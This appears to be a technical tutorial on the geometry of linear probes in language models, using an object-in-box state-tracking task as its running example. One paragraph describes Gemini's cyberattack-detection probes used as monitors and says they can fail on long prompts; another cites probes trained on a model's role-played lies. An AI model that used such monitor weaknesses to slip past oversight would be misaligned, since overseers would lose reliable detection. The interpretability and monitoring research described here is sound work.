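# The geometry of linear probes in language models: opposed class vectors, nested subspaces, and how present and removed states are encoded

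## Activations, linear probes and the three states of an object

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's activations to find out what information they hold, without changing the network itself. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method in work on image recognition and compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. Language model researchers use probes to look for a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a sentence or the location of an object in a story.

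Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy, but training also produces a vector for each answer the probe can give. Two of these vectors may point in the same direction or in opposite directions, or one may lie in the space spanned by several others. It is harder to tell whether this geometry reveals anything about how the model stores a concept than to tell whether the probe's answers are correct.

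### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, the words or pieces of words into which a program cuts the text. For each token the model looks up a starting vector, which is just a list of numbers. It then runs these vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and every layer computes an update for every token and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of models, write it as a plain sum:

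h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector and h_ℓ its vector after layer ℓ. The term a_k is what the attention part of layer k adds; attention carries information from one token to another. The term m_k comes from a small network, the multi-layer perceptron, that works on each token separately. (The formula leaves out a normalising step that models apply along the way.)

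Suppose a token's activation has two numbers instead of thousands and starts at (1, 0). The first layer adds (0, 2) and the second adds (−1, 1), so the activation ends at (0, 3). The second layer cancelled the initial 1, which would otherwise have stayed, because everything in the sum remains there unless some layer subtracts it.

An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. These models process text from left to right, so an activation can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. In the sentence "Remove the candle from Box 2", the activation at "candle" can reflect the word "Remove" but not the number 2. Anyone who trains a probe must therefore choose both a token and a layer.

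Elhage and colleagues explain why the individual numbers in a residual stream activation are an unreliable guide to its meaning. One could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that acts on it, and the model would behave exactly as before. The rotation would change the individual numbers but preserve lengths and angles, which is one reason to describe activations by directions and angles.

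### The linear probe

To build a probe, a researcher collects labeled activations from one layer and fits a linear classifier, which scores each class using only multiplication and addition. Alain and Bengio write the probe as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation. Each class has one row in the matrix W, called its class vector, and one number in the list b, called its bias.

The probe scores each class by multiplying the activation and the class vector number by number, adding up the products, and adding the bias. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

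Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the probe has three classes, A, B and C, with class vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) and biases 0, 0 and 1. The scores are 2, 1 and −2. Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the probe predicts class A. The bias of 1 raises the score of class C by the same amount for every activation, which is useful if class C is common.

Training adjusts W and b to minimize the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the right label. In the example, this loss is 0.33 if A is right and 1.33 if B is. Alain and Bengio note that the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution.

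Each class vector has as many numbers as an activation, so it lies in the same space and can be compared with activations and other class vectors. A probe with hidden layers has no such single vector for each class. It may well extract more information from an activation, but it is then harder to tell whether that information was already accessible there or the probe computed it. Even for linear probes, Barez and colleagues warn that a correct reading shows that the information is available, but not whether the model uses it.

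### Directions, angles and subspaces

A vector has a length and a direction. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, by Pythagoras. Dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but length 1. Much of the work on probes assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, aimed to make this idea precise and connected it to reading concepts with linear probes and to controlling a model by changing its activations. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings, and list cases where it fails.

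Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) that gives 24/25, or 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it gives 0, which means they are at a right angle. For (3, 4) and (−3, −4) it gives −1, and vectors with a value near −1 are called antipodal. The vectors' lengths don't affect the result, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1.

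A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. In the plane, the multiples of (0.6, 0.8) form a line through the origin, which is a one-dimensional subspace. Adding a second direction that is not parallel to the first gives the whole plane. An activation made up of several thousand numbers lies in a space with that many dimensions, so a fifty-dimensional subspace spans only a small fraction of them.

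The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the point in the subspace nearest to that vector. Projecting (3, 4) onto the horizontal axis gives (3, 0), which has length 3. The original vector has length 5, so the projection keeps 60% of the length. Projecting (5, 0) onto the line along the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) means multiplying that unit vector by the dot product of the two, 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, which gives (1.8, 2.4). This also keeps 60% of the length, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.6. For projection onto a line, the fraction of length kept always equals the absolute value of the cosine similarity. It is therefore the same for a vector and its opposite. For example, (−5, 0) projects to (−1.8, −2.4), which is as long as (1.8, 2.4).

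Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For example, the four points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose average is (0, 0), spread widely along the rising diagonal and only a little along the falling one. The rising diagonal is the first principal component. It accounts for 36 of the 40 units of total squared distance from the average, or 90% of the variance. The falling diagonal is the second component and accounts for the remaining 10%.

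Keeping only the first component projects the plane onto a line. The points (3, 3) and (−3, −3) stay where they are, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both move to (0, 0). So a subspace that summarises a cloud of points very well overall can still lose some of the points completely. The points can be any vectors, such as activations or the class vectors of several hundred probes.

### Objects in boxes

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, devised a task that gives these tools something definite to look for. A text describes which objects are in which numbered boxes and then changes the arrangement, one operation at a time. It ends in an unfinished sentence about one box, for the model to complete. A short specimen:

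> The spoon is in Box 1, the candle is in Box 2, the ribbon is in Box 3. Put the coin into Box 2. Remove the candle from Box 2. Move the spoon in Box 1 to Box 3. Box 3 contains the

The right continuation names the ribbon and the spoon. Had the last sentence been about Box 2, only the coin would have been right.

Kim and Schuster used seven boxes, a stock of 100 everyday objects, at most three objects per box and twelve operations per text. They chose boxes so that general knowledge wouldn't help a model guess the contents. A model may have learned from its training text that eggs tend to end up in bowls, but nothing makes a ribbon more likely to be in Box 3 than in Box 5. They also wanted no single word to give the answer away. An earlier data set about beakers of coloured liquid had that weakness, because "drain the fourth beaker" shows that the beaker is empty, whatever happened before.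 In that data set, 62.7% of the tested beaker states also matched the initial ones, so a classifier could get most states right without using the operations.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapt Kim and Schuster's task by changing "Box 1 contains the apple" to "The apple is in Box 1". They do this so that a model cannot complete the last sentence by copying an earlier one, and so that the object always comes before the box number. Every object they use is a single token for the models they examine.

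They then trained a separate linear probe for each pairing of an object with a box, 700 in all, at one layer at a time. Each probe has three classes, "exists", "removed" and "does not exist", or in plainer words present, removed and never present. The state belongs to the pair and not to the object alone, as the specimen makes clear once all its operations are done:

| Object and box | What happened | State |
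|---|---|---|
| coin, Box 2 | put in | present |
| candle, Box 2 | there at first, then taken out | removed |
| spoon, Box 1 | there at first, then moved away | removed |
| spoon, Box 3 | moved in | present |
| candle, Box 1 | nothing | never present |

With seven boxes and at most three objects in each, no more than 21 of the 700 pairs can be present at a time. Nearly all the rest have never been present.

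The name "never present" is slightly inaccurate for the third label, because Tang and colleagues take the labels for their main probes from the current phrase only. At the "2" of "Remove the candle from Box 2", the pair of ribbon and Box 3 therefore seems to count as "does not exist", although the opening sentence put the ribbon in Box 3. They also trained a second set of probes, whose labels carry over from phrase to phrase.

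### One axis, opposed directions or a larger subspace

Removed and never-present objects are equivalent for completing the last sentence, because neither is in the box and the model should name neither, but they have different histories. Kim and Schuster generate only operations that are possible at the time, so every removed pair in their texts was once a present pair. Tang and colleagues reasoned from this dependency that the class vector for "removed" should resemble the one for "exists" more than the one for "does not exist". The opposite prediction was equally plausible, since a model that only has to name the box's contents might represent both kinds of absence similarly.

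A model might lay out the three states in at least three ways. It might use one axis for how firmly the object is in the box, with never present at 0, present at 1, and removed at 0 or somewhere in between. It might use opposed directions, where the activation shifts one way from never present if the object is present, to +1, and the opposite way if it has been removed, to −1. Or it might need a larger subspace, for example with one dimension for "has been in this box" and another for "is in it now". Never present would then be at (0, 0), present at (1, 1) and removed at (1, 0).

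Cosine similarity can help decide between these layouts, but its value depends on the reference point. If the shifts to present and removed are measured from never present, their cosine similarity is 1 on the single axis (provided that removed does not fall all the way back to 0, where there is no shift to measure), −1 with opposed directions and 0.71 in the two-dimensional layout. If they are measured from the average of the three positions, the two-dimensional layout gives −0.32, although the activations have not changed. All these figures describe the positions of activations, and a probe's class vectors need not point in the same directions as the shifts between them.

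The answer matters in practice because people have begun to rely on probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google runs on its public Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, at a tiny fraction of the cost of using a second model as a monitor. It also reports that probes trained only on short prompts can fail on long ones. A monitor that detects only whether something is present now would give the same reading for something withdrawn as for something that was never there. If the model does distinguish the two along a dimension that nobody thought to probe, the monitor's accuracy at detecting presence would not reveal the distinction.

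## What the weight vectors of a probe represent

A class vector is part of a rule for telling labels apart, so it may not resemble the activations it helps classify. The data determine only the differences between class vectors, not any single class vector. The directions of those differences can keep changing long after the probe has stopped making mistakes.

### What softmax leaves open

Take the earlier probe with class vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). For the activation (2, 1) it gave the scores 2, 1 and −2. If we add (1, 1) to all three class vectors, every score goes up by 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3, to 5, 4 and 1. In the softmax formula, a factor of e³ now appears above and below the line and cancels. The probabilities are still 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The same holds for any activation h and any added vector v:

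e^(w_k·h + v·h + b_k) / Σ_j e^(w_j·h + v·h + b_j) = e^(w_k·h + b_k) / Σ_j e^(w_j·h + b_j)

No amount of data can tell the original probe from the shifted one, but their cosine similarities differ:

| Added to every class vector | A | B | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 |

All three rows describe the same classifier, because the log odds of A against B are (w_A − w_B)·h + b_A − b_B, and w_A − w_B is (1, −1) in every row. Adding the same vector to both class vectors does not change this difference, but it can change the angle between them. Subtracting their midpoint makes any two different class vectors exactly antipodal, and adding a long enough vector to both makes them nearly parallel.

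Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, train one probe to predict the right answer and another to predict the answer the model will choose. They treat each probe's class vectors as spanning a subspace, and they correlate the two probes' scores for the first answer option. Adding the same vector v to all of a probe's class vectors would leave its predictions unchanged, but it could change both the subspace and the correlation. It can add a direction to the subspace that plays no part in the classification, and it adds v·h to the first option's score on every question, where h is the hidden state.

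Centring solves this problem by subtracting the average of all the class vectors from each of them. This removes any shared shift, so every equivalent version of the probe yields the same centred class vectors. (Those in the first row of the table are already centred, so the centred cosine of A and B is 0.) Centred vectors also have the smallest total squared length of all the equivalent versions. However, they must add up to zero, which tends to make the cosines between them negative even if the classes are unrelated.

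Papers differ in how they treat centring. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, point out that softmax class vectors are defined only up to a shared shift. They treat centring as optional because their interventions on the model use differences between class vectors. Tang and colleagues compare the class vectors of their box probes by cosine similarity without mentioning centring.

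### How training picks the shift

Since the data cannot determine the shared shift, the training procedure does. For a training example with activation h, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a class vector w_k is (p_k − 1)h if k is the right class, and p_k h if it is not. Here p_k is the probability the probe gave to class k. Added up over all the classes, these gradients come to

(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K − 1)h = 0

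because the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, if A is the right answer, a step of gradient descent moves A's vector by 0.28h, B's by −0.27h and C's by −0.01h, all multiplied by the learning rate. The three movements cancel.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, leaves the average of the class vectors unchanged in a language model's output layer, which is a softmax classifier with one class vector for every token in the vocabulary. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) traces this to a general principle that resembles Noether's theorem in physics. If some continuous change to the weights leaves the loss unchanged, then, under a mild condition, training in very small steps conserves a corresponding quantity. Adding the same vector to every class vector leaves the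 softmax loss unchanged, so training conserves the sum of the class vectors.

A probe that starts from zero therefore stays centred under gradient descent, while one that starts from random numbers keeps the average of its initial class vectors. Weighting rare classes more heavily doesn't change this, because it multiplies all the gradients from one example by the same number. But weight decay gradually pulls the sum of the class vectors towards zero, because it shrinks each vector slightly at every step.

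Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models, does not preserve the sum of the class vectors. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. At the first step, this ratio is +1 or −1 for any weight whose gradient isn't zero. In the example, both entries of A's vector therefore rise by the learning rate and those of B's and C's fall by the same amount, even though C's gradient was about twenty times smaller than B's, so the sum changes after a single step.

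The drift can be large. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained language models with 125 million to 760 million parameters and found that under Adam the average of the token vectors was 63% to 82% as long as a typical token vector. When they changed Adam to use the same divisor for all tokens, the figure fell to between 1% and 3%. They attribute the drift to extremely uneven word frequencies, so a probe with three classes may drift much less. But nothing keeps its class vectors centred, and subtracting their average after training is easy.

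By the gradient formula, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of some activation to the class vector, positive if the activation belongs to the class and negative if it doesn't. A vector that started at zero is therefore a weighted sum of the training activations. Leask and Al Moubayed found that they could rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations and keep its performance. A sum that includes negative weights can easily point in a direction in which no activation lies.

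### Reading directions and encoding directions

The encoding direction of a concept is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Researchers usually estimate it by subtracting one class's average activation from another's. For example, *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gets a direction for shape by subtracting the average activation for red circles from that for red squares. The reading direction is the one along which a probe best tells the classes apart. If the noise in the activations is uneven or correlated, the angle between the two directions can be large.

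Linear discriminant analysis, an older relative of the softmax probe, has a formula that makes the relation explicit:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The encoding direction is μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The reading direction is w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number in the activation varies within a class and how the numbers vary together. The two directions are parallel if the variation within a class is equally strong in all directions. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, w is the best possible reading direction, and a softmax probe trained on enough data will approach it.

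Neuroscientists, who use linear classifiers to decode brain recordings, ran into this problem before people trained probes on language models. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a surgeon who relied on a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights (1, −1), so the two weights are equal in magnitude even though the second channel contains none of the brain signal.

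In Haufe and colleagues' next example, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ only in the first channel. The noise has variance 1.02 in the first channel and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30. The formula gives a w proportional to (1, 2), which puts twice as much weight on the channel that holds no information about the class. This helps because noise that pushes the first channel up tends to push the second down. Adding twice the second channel to the first therefore cuts the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and leaves the distance between the class averages at 3. In their simulated data, the correlation with the class label was 0.83 for the first channel alone, 0.04 for the second, and 0.92 for the combination.

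They also show that multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data recovers the encoding direction, up to a scaling factor. In this example, it turns (1, 2) into a multiple of (1, 0), which correctly leaves out the second channel. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this correction because decoders often assign weight to sources that only help cancel noise. The study then keeps only the absolute values, since arbitrary factors can affect the signs. That is sensible for finding active brain regions, but the signs are needed to tell whether two directions are opposed.

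Encoding directions and class vectors also differ in a more basic way, even without noise. An encoding direction is a displacement between activations, whereas a class vector lists how fast a score rises per unit of activation along each axis. If we stretch one axis of the activation space by a factor of eight, displacements along it become eight times longer, but a weight on that axis must become eight times smaller to give the same score. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) place a probe's vector in the dual space and call adding it directly to an activation a "type mismatch". They tested this direct addition on the model Gemma-3-4B, using a probe for third-person verbs to shift the model's next word from "maintain" towards "maintains". Along the way, unrelated words such as "to" gained a good deal of probability. When they instead added the probe's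 vector in the dual space, probability moved directly from the base verbs to their third-person forms.

A probe's class vectors can have a very simple arrangement even when the activations are curved. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers and found that its activations traced a curve as the average of the numbers changed. They stress that the cosines between their class vectors describe the boundaries between classes, not where the activations are. In one of their illustrations, the activations spread over a three-dimensional spiral surface, but the class vectors for the three classes all lie on a single line.

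### Three states, worked through

The gap between reading and encoding matters for the three states of an object in a box, because two states that a model encodes almost identically can still have opposed class vectors. Suppose that only two axes of the activation matter. Axis 1 registers whether the current phrase mentions this object and this box, and axis 2 registers the operation. A mention moves the activation a long way, and the operation moves it only a little:

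| State | Average activation | Class vector after one step, divided by the learning rate | Maximum-margin class vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| never present | (0, 0) | (−2.67, 0) | (−0.25, 0) |
| present | (4, 0.5) | (1.33, 0.5) | (0.125, 1) |
| removed | (4, −0.5) | (1.33, −0.5) | (0.125, −1) |
| Cosine of present and removed | +0.97 | +0.75 | −0.97 |

The other two averages lie in almost the same direction from the never-present average. The vectors to them have a dot product of 16 − 0.25 = 15.75, and each has a squared length of 16.25, so their cosine similarity is 0.97.

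Suppose we train a probe on these three points, with all weights and biases starting at zero. It initially gives every class a probability of 1/3, so the first step of gradient descent adds two thirds of a class's own point to its vector and subtracts one third of each of the other two, all scaled by the learning rate. The class vectors are then proportional to the centred class averages, meaning each class's point minus the average of all three, (2.67, 0). The cosine between present and removed is (1.78 − 0.25)/(1.78 + 0.25) = 0.75.

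The last column shows the class vectors that training ends up with. They have the smallest total squared length for which the correct class scores at least 1 more than each other class at every training point. With biases of 1 for never present and 0 for the other two, each class scores exactly 1 at its own training point, where the other two score 0. At (4, 0.5), for example, present scores 0.125 × 4 + 1 × 0.5 = 1, removed scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and never present scores −1 + 1 = 0. The cosine between present and removed is (0.0156 − 1)/(0.0156 + 1) = −0.97.

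The signs flip because small separations require large weights. Present and removed differ only on axis 2, and only by 1. Present's lead over removed must go from −1 to +1 over that distance, so their weights on axis 2 must differ by 2. The smallest weights that do this are +1 and −1. Present's lead over never present must also change by 2, but axis 2 already supplies 0.5 of this. Axis 1 has to supply the other 1.5 over a distance of 4, which takes a weight difference of only 0.375. The class vectors of present and removed are therefore eight times as large along axis 2 as along axis 1, whereas their activations have the opposite ratio.

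The class vectors become more opposed as the model encodes the two states closer together. If we halve the effect of the operation, so that the averages are (4, 0.25) and (4, −0.25), their cosine rises to 0.99. The maximum-margin class vectors become (0.125, 2) and (0.125, −2), and their cosine falls to −0.99.

The cosine between the present and removed averages is positive, and the cosine between their class vectors is negative, for both reference points. If we centre the averages and the class vectors, the cosines are +0.75 for the averages and −0.97 for the class vectors. If we measure both relative to the never-present class, they are +0.97 and −0.75.

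Class vectors can also be opposed when present and removed do not lie on opposite sides of never present. If we move both up axis 2 by half a unit, present is at (4, 1) and removed is at (4, 0). Removed now differs from never present only on axis 1, which makes this the two-dimensional layout described earlier with its first axis stretched. The maximum-margin class vectors are now (0, 1) for present and (0.25, −1) for removed, and their cosine is still −0.97.

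Haufe and colleagues' correction recovers the encoding in the original example. The three averages have a variance of 3.56 on axis 1 and 0.17 on axis 2, with no covariance between the axes. Multiplying each component of the maximum-margin vectors for present and removed by the variance on its axis gives (0.44, 0.17) and (0.44, −0.17). These are one third of the centred averages, so their cosine is again +0.75.

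### How long the probe trained

If the training data is separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every example right, a probe has no optimal weights of finite length, because making such a classifier's weights larger always lowers its loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights still converges under gradient descent to the maximum-margin solution, even though the loss has no explicit margin term. Once the weights are large, the gradient comes almost entirely from the few examples closest to the boundary, so those examples determine the direction. The result also holds for almost all separable data sets with more than two classes, and the final direction doesn't depend on the initial weights.

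Soudry and colleagues note that gradient descent treats the bias as one more weight, so the quantity it minimises in the limit includes the squared biases. The standard maximum-margin problem leaves them out, but both versions have the same solution in the three-state example.

The weights approach the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. Their distance from it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes late training as a phase in which the weights mostly get longer while their direction slowly rotates. Soudry and colleagues observed this lengthening in an image classifier that had no training errors left after 2,000 passes through the data. Over the next 2,000 passes, the length of its last layer of weights still grew from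 25.9 to 27.5.

For the three states, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 on the sum of the three losses gives approximately these values:

| Steps | Cosine of the class vectors for present and removed |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 |
| 43 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.4 |
| 1,000 | −0.85 |
| 10,000 | −0.92 |
| 100,000 | −0.94 |
| limit | −0.97 |

This probe classifies all three points correctly from the second step onwards, while its class vectors go from pointing in similar directions to pointing in nearly opposite ones, so accuracy doesn't show whether the geometry has settled. A short run tends to leave the class vectors closer to the centred averages, and a long run closer to the maximum-margin solution. A learning rate ten times smaller needs about ten times as many steps to get equally far.

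Adam updates the weights differently from gradient descent and may also reach a different final direction. After its first step in this example, the class vectors for present and removed are proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0, or −0.38 after centring. When Soudry and colleagues ran Adam for two million passes on a small data set with one stretched axis, it did not reach the maximum-margin direction that gradient descent approached. This is relevant to the box study because Tang and colleagues trained their probes with Adam for only five passes.

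If the classes overlap, the loss has a minimum at a finite weight-vector length, and long enough training will reach it. Weight decay also creates such a minimum, though generally not in the maximum-margin direction. But activations have thousands of dimensions, and when there are more dimensions than training examples, almost any labelling of the data is separable. Anyone who has trained a probe can compute the class averages from the same labelled activations, without further training, and compare their centred cosines with those of the class vectors.

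## When two class vectors point in opposite directions

There is no agreed threshold for how close to −1 the cosine similarity of two vectors must be for them to count as antipodal. A cosine of −0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 154 degrees, −0.99 to about 172 degrees, and −1 to exactly 180 degrees. How surprising such a value is depends on where the vectors come from. For example, the centred class vectors of a two-class probe always have a cosine similarity of −1.

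### What to expect when there is nothing to find

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the typical size of their cosine. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square is 1/d on average. The cosine is therefore 0, give or take about 1/√d. In 384 dimensions that is 0.051, or about 3 degrees either side of a right angle.

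The range of cosines between random vectors narrows as the number of dimensions grows. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that 99.9% of random pairs have cosines between −0.036 and 0.036 in about 8,000 dimensions, the size of an activation in Llama-3.1-70B. The paper plots this range as a shaded band behind the cosines between its probes' weight vectors, as evidence that the vectors are unrelated.

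For probes, that band is probably too narrow. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that the activations they studied had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. A probe trained by gradient descent from zero is a weighted sum of activations, so it mostly stays within the directions along which they vary. If the activations vary about equally along 100 directions, the cosine between two unrelated probes is typically about 1/√100 = 0.1, well outside the band.

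*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linear encoding alone doesn't guarantee that unrelated concepts lie at right angles, as researchers often assume. Two different concepts can have almost the same encoding direction or almost the same reading direction, and a single concept's encoding and reading directions can be almost at a right angle. These cases disappear only if both kinds of vectors have lengths close to 1.

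Input token embeddings have another baseline for cosine similarity. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) finds that any two tokens have quite similar embeddings in almost all the models it covers, and that cosines near −1 seem to be "unheard of". A large component shared by all the embeddings would have this effect.

Centred class vectors have a negative baseline, because they add up to zero. Suppose there are K of them, all of length 1, and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This has to be 0, so c = −1/(K − 1):

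| Number of classes | Cosine between any two centred class vectors |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.33 |
| 10 | −0.11 |
| 30 | −0.03 |

Three random vectors of equal length are nearly at right angles to each other, but subtracting their average from each one moves all three pairwise cosines to about −0.5. A cosine of −0.5 between two of three class vectors centered this way is therefore not evidence that the two classes are opposed.

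The symmetric arrangement is called a simplex. With three classes, the vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and with four, to the corners of a tetrahedron. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that deep classifiers approach this arrangement late in training. The activations of each class cluster around their average, while the centred class averages and the last layer's class vectors spread out into the same simplex. With K classes, the cosine between any two centred averages, or any two class vectors, converges to −1/(K − 1), the greatest separation possible for centred vectors at equal angles. Training a probe doesn't change the model's activations, so only the probe's class vectors can move towards this arrangement.

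As an alternative to softmax, Sarfati and colleagues describe training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. The vectors of these classifiers don't have to add up to zero, but they may still tend to oppose one another because every example of one class counts as a "no" for all the others.

### Three vectors share 360 degrees

With three classes, the centred vectors sum to zero, so they all lie in one plane. Laid end to end, they form a triangle, so the angles between their directions add up to 360 degrees. If two of the vectors are almost opposite, the angles they make with the third add up to only a little over 180 degrees.

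Let a and b be two centred class vectors of length 1 with cosine r. The third vector is c = −(a + b). Its squared length is 1 + 1 + 2r = 2(1 + r), and its dot product with a is −1 − r. The cosine between a and c is therefore

−(1 + r)/√(2(1 + r)) = −√((1 + r)/2)

and the cosine between b and c is the same.

| Cosine between a and b | Cosine of each with c | Length of c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.71 | 1.41 |
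| −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| −0.8 | −0.32 | 0.63 |
| −0.9 | −0.22 | 0.45 |
| −0.97 | −0.12 | 0.24 |

Tang and colleagues report that the vectors for present and removed point in nearly opposite directions just before layer 5 of CodeLlama-13B, while both are closer to orthogonal to the third class vector. If the three vectors are centred, and those for present and removed are equally long, the second result follows from the first. For example, when the cosine between present and removed is r = −0.9, the third vector is at 103 degrees to each of them. The vectors in the box study are not constrained to be exactly centred, so this rule applies to them only roughly.

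The third vector's direction also depends on the lengths of a and b. If a is twice as long as b and r is still −0.9, the third vector has a cosine of −0.93 with a and +0.68 with b. If a and b are equally long, the third vector shrinks towards zero as they approach exact opposition, so a small error can turn it in any direction.

Even −0.5 is the wrong baseline if two of the three classes are rare. Tang and colleagues weight each class by the inverse of its frequency so the common "does not exist" label doesn't dominate. With this weighting, one step of gradient descent from zero makes the class vectors proportional to the centred class averages. If we shuffle the labels so that there is nothing to learn, the class averages differ from the overall average only by sampling error, which is much larger for rare classes.

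The errors of two equally rare classes are nearly at right angles in a space with many dimensions, so we can place their averages at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the common class at (0, 0). Subtracting the mean of these three points gives (2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, −1/3). The cosine between the rare classes is −0.8, and each has a cosine of −0.32 with the common class. A probe trained on meaningless labels can therefore produce two strongly opposed classes and a third that is not far from orthogonal to both. Further training or a different optimiser would change the exact figures, so training the same probe on shuffled labels is a safer way to measure the baseline than relying on a formula.

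### Weighting directions by how much the data vary

Ordinary cosine similarity treats all directions equally. But a weight has no effect on a probe's predictions if it lies along a direction in which the activations never vary. Mahalanobis cosine similarity takes this into account by putting the covariance matrix of the activations, Σ, into every dot product:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

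The Mahalanobis cosine of two class vectors equals the correlation between the scores they give to the same activations. Suppose the vectors are (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26 = −0.92, so the vectors look nearly opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 0.25)/(100 + 0.25) = 0.995, because both vectors rank the activations in almost the same order.

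In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues used the Mahalanobis cosine to predict how well a probe trained on one kind of true and false statement would work on another. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For each pair of data sets, they computed the cosine between the transferred probe and a probe trained on the target data. A linear fit to these cosines explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosines.

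Their data include a case of real opposition. They told a model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as a lie. Probes trained on these "expectation-inverted" lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so they usually ranked a true statement and a false one in the wrong order.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the test to three models, several layers and 24 data sets on truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks. With Mahalanobis cosine, R² was at least 0.93 in every condition. With ordinary cosine, it was at most about 0.72 and fell to 0.06 on the general language tasks.

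They also explain why the relation is nearly a straight line. Let s be the distance between the two class averages along the probe's direction, divided by the typical spread within a class. If the classes are equally common and the scores within each follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the best possible probe separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both are S-shaped functions of s that flatten at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79, and a cosine of −0.5 to 0.21. The inverted probes' AUROC of 0.28 corresponds to a cosine of about −0.38.

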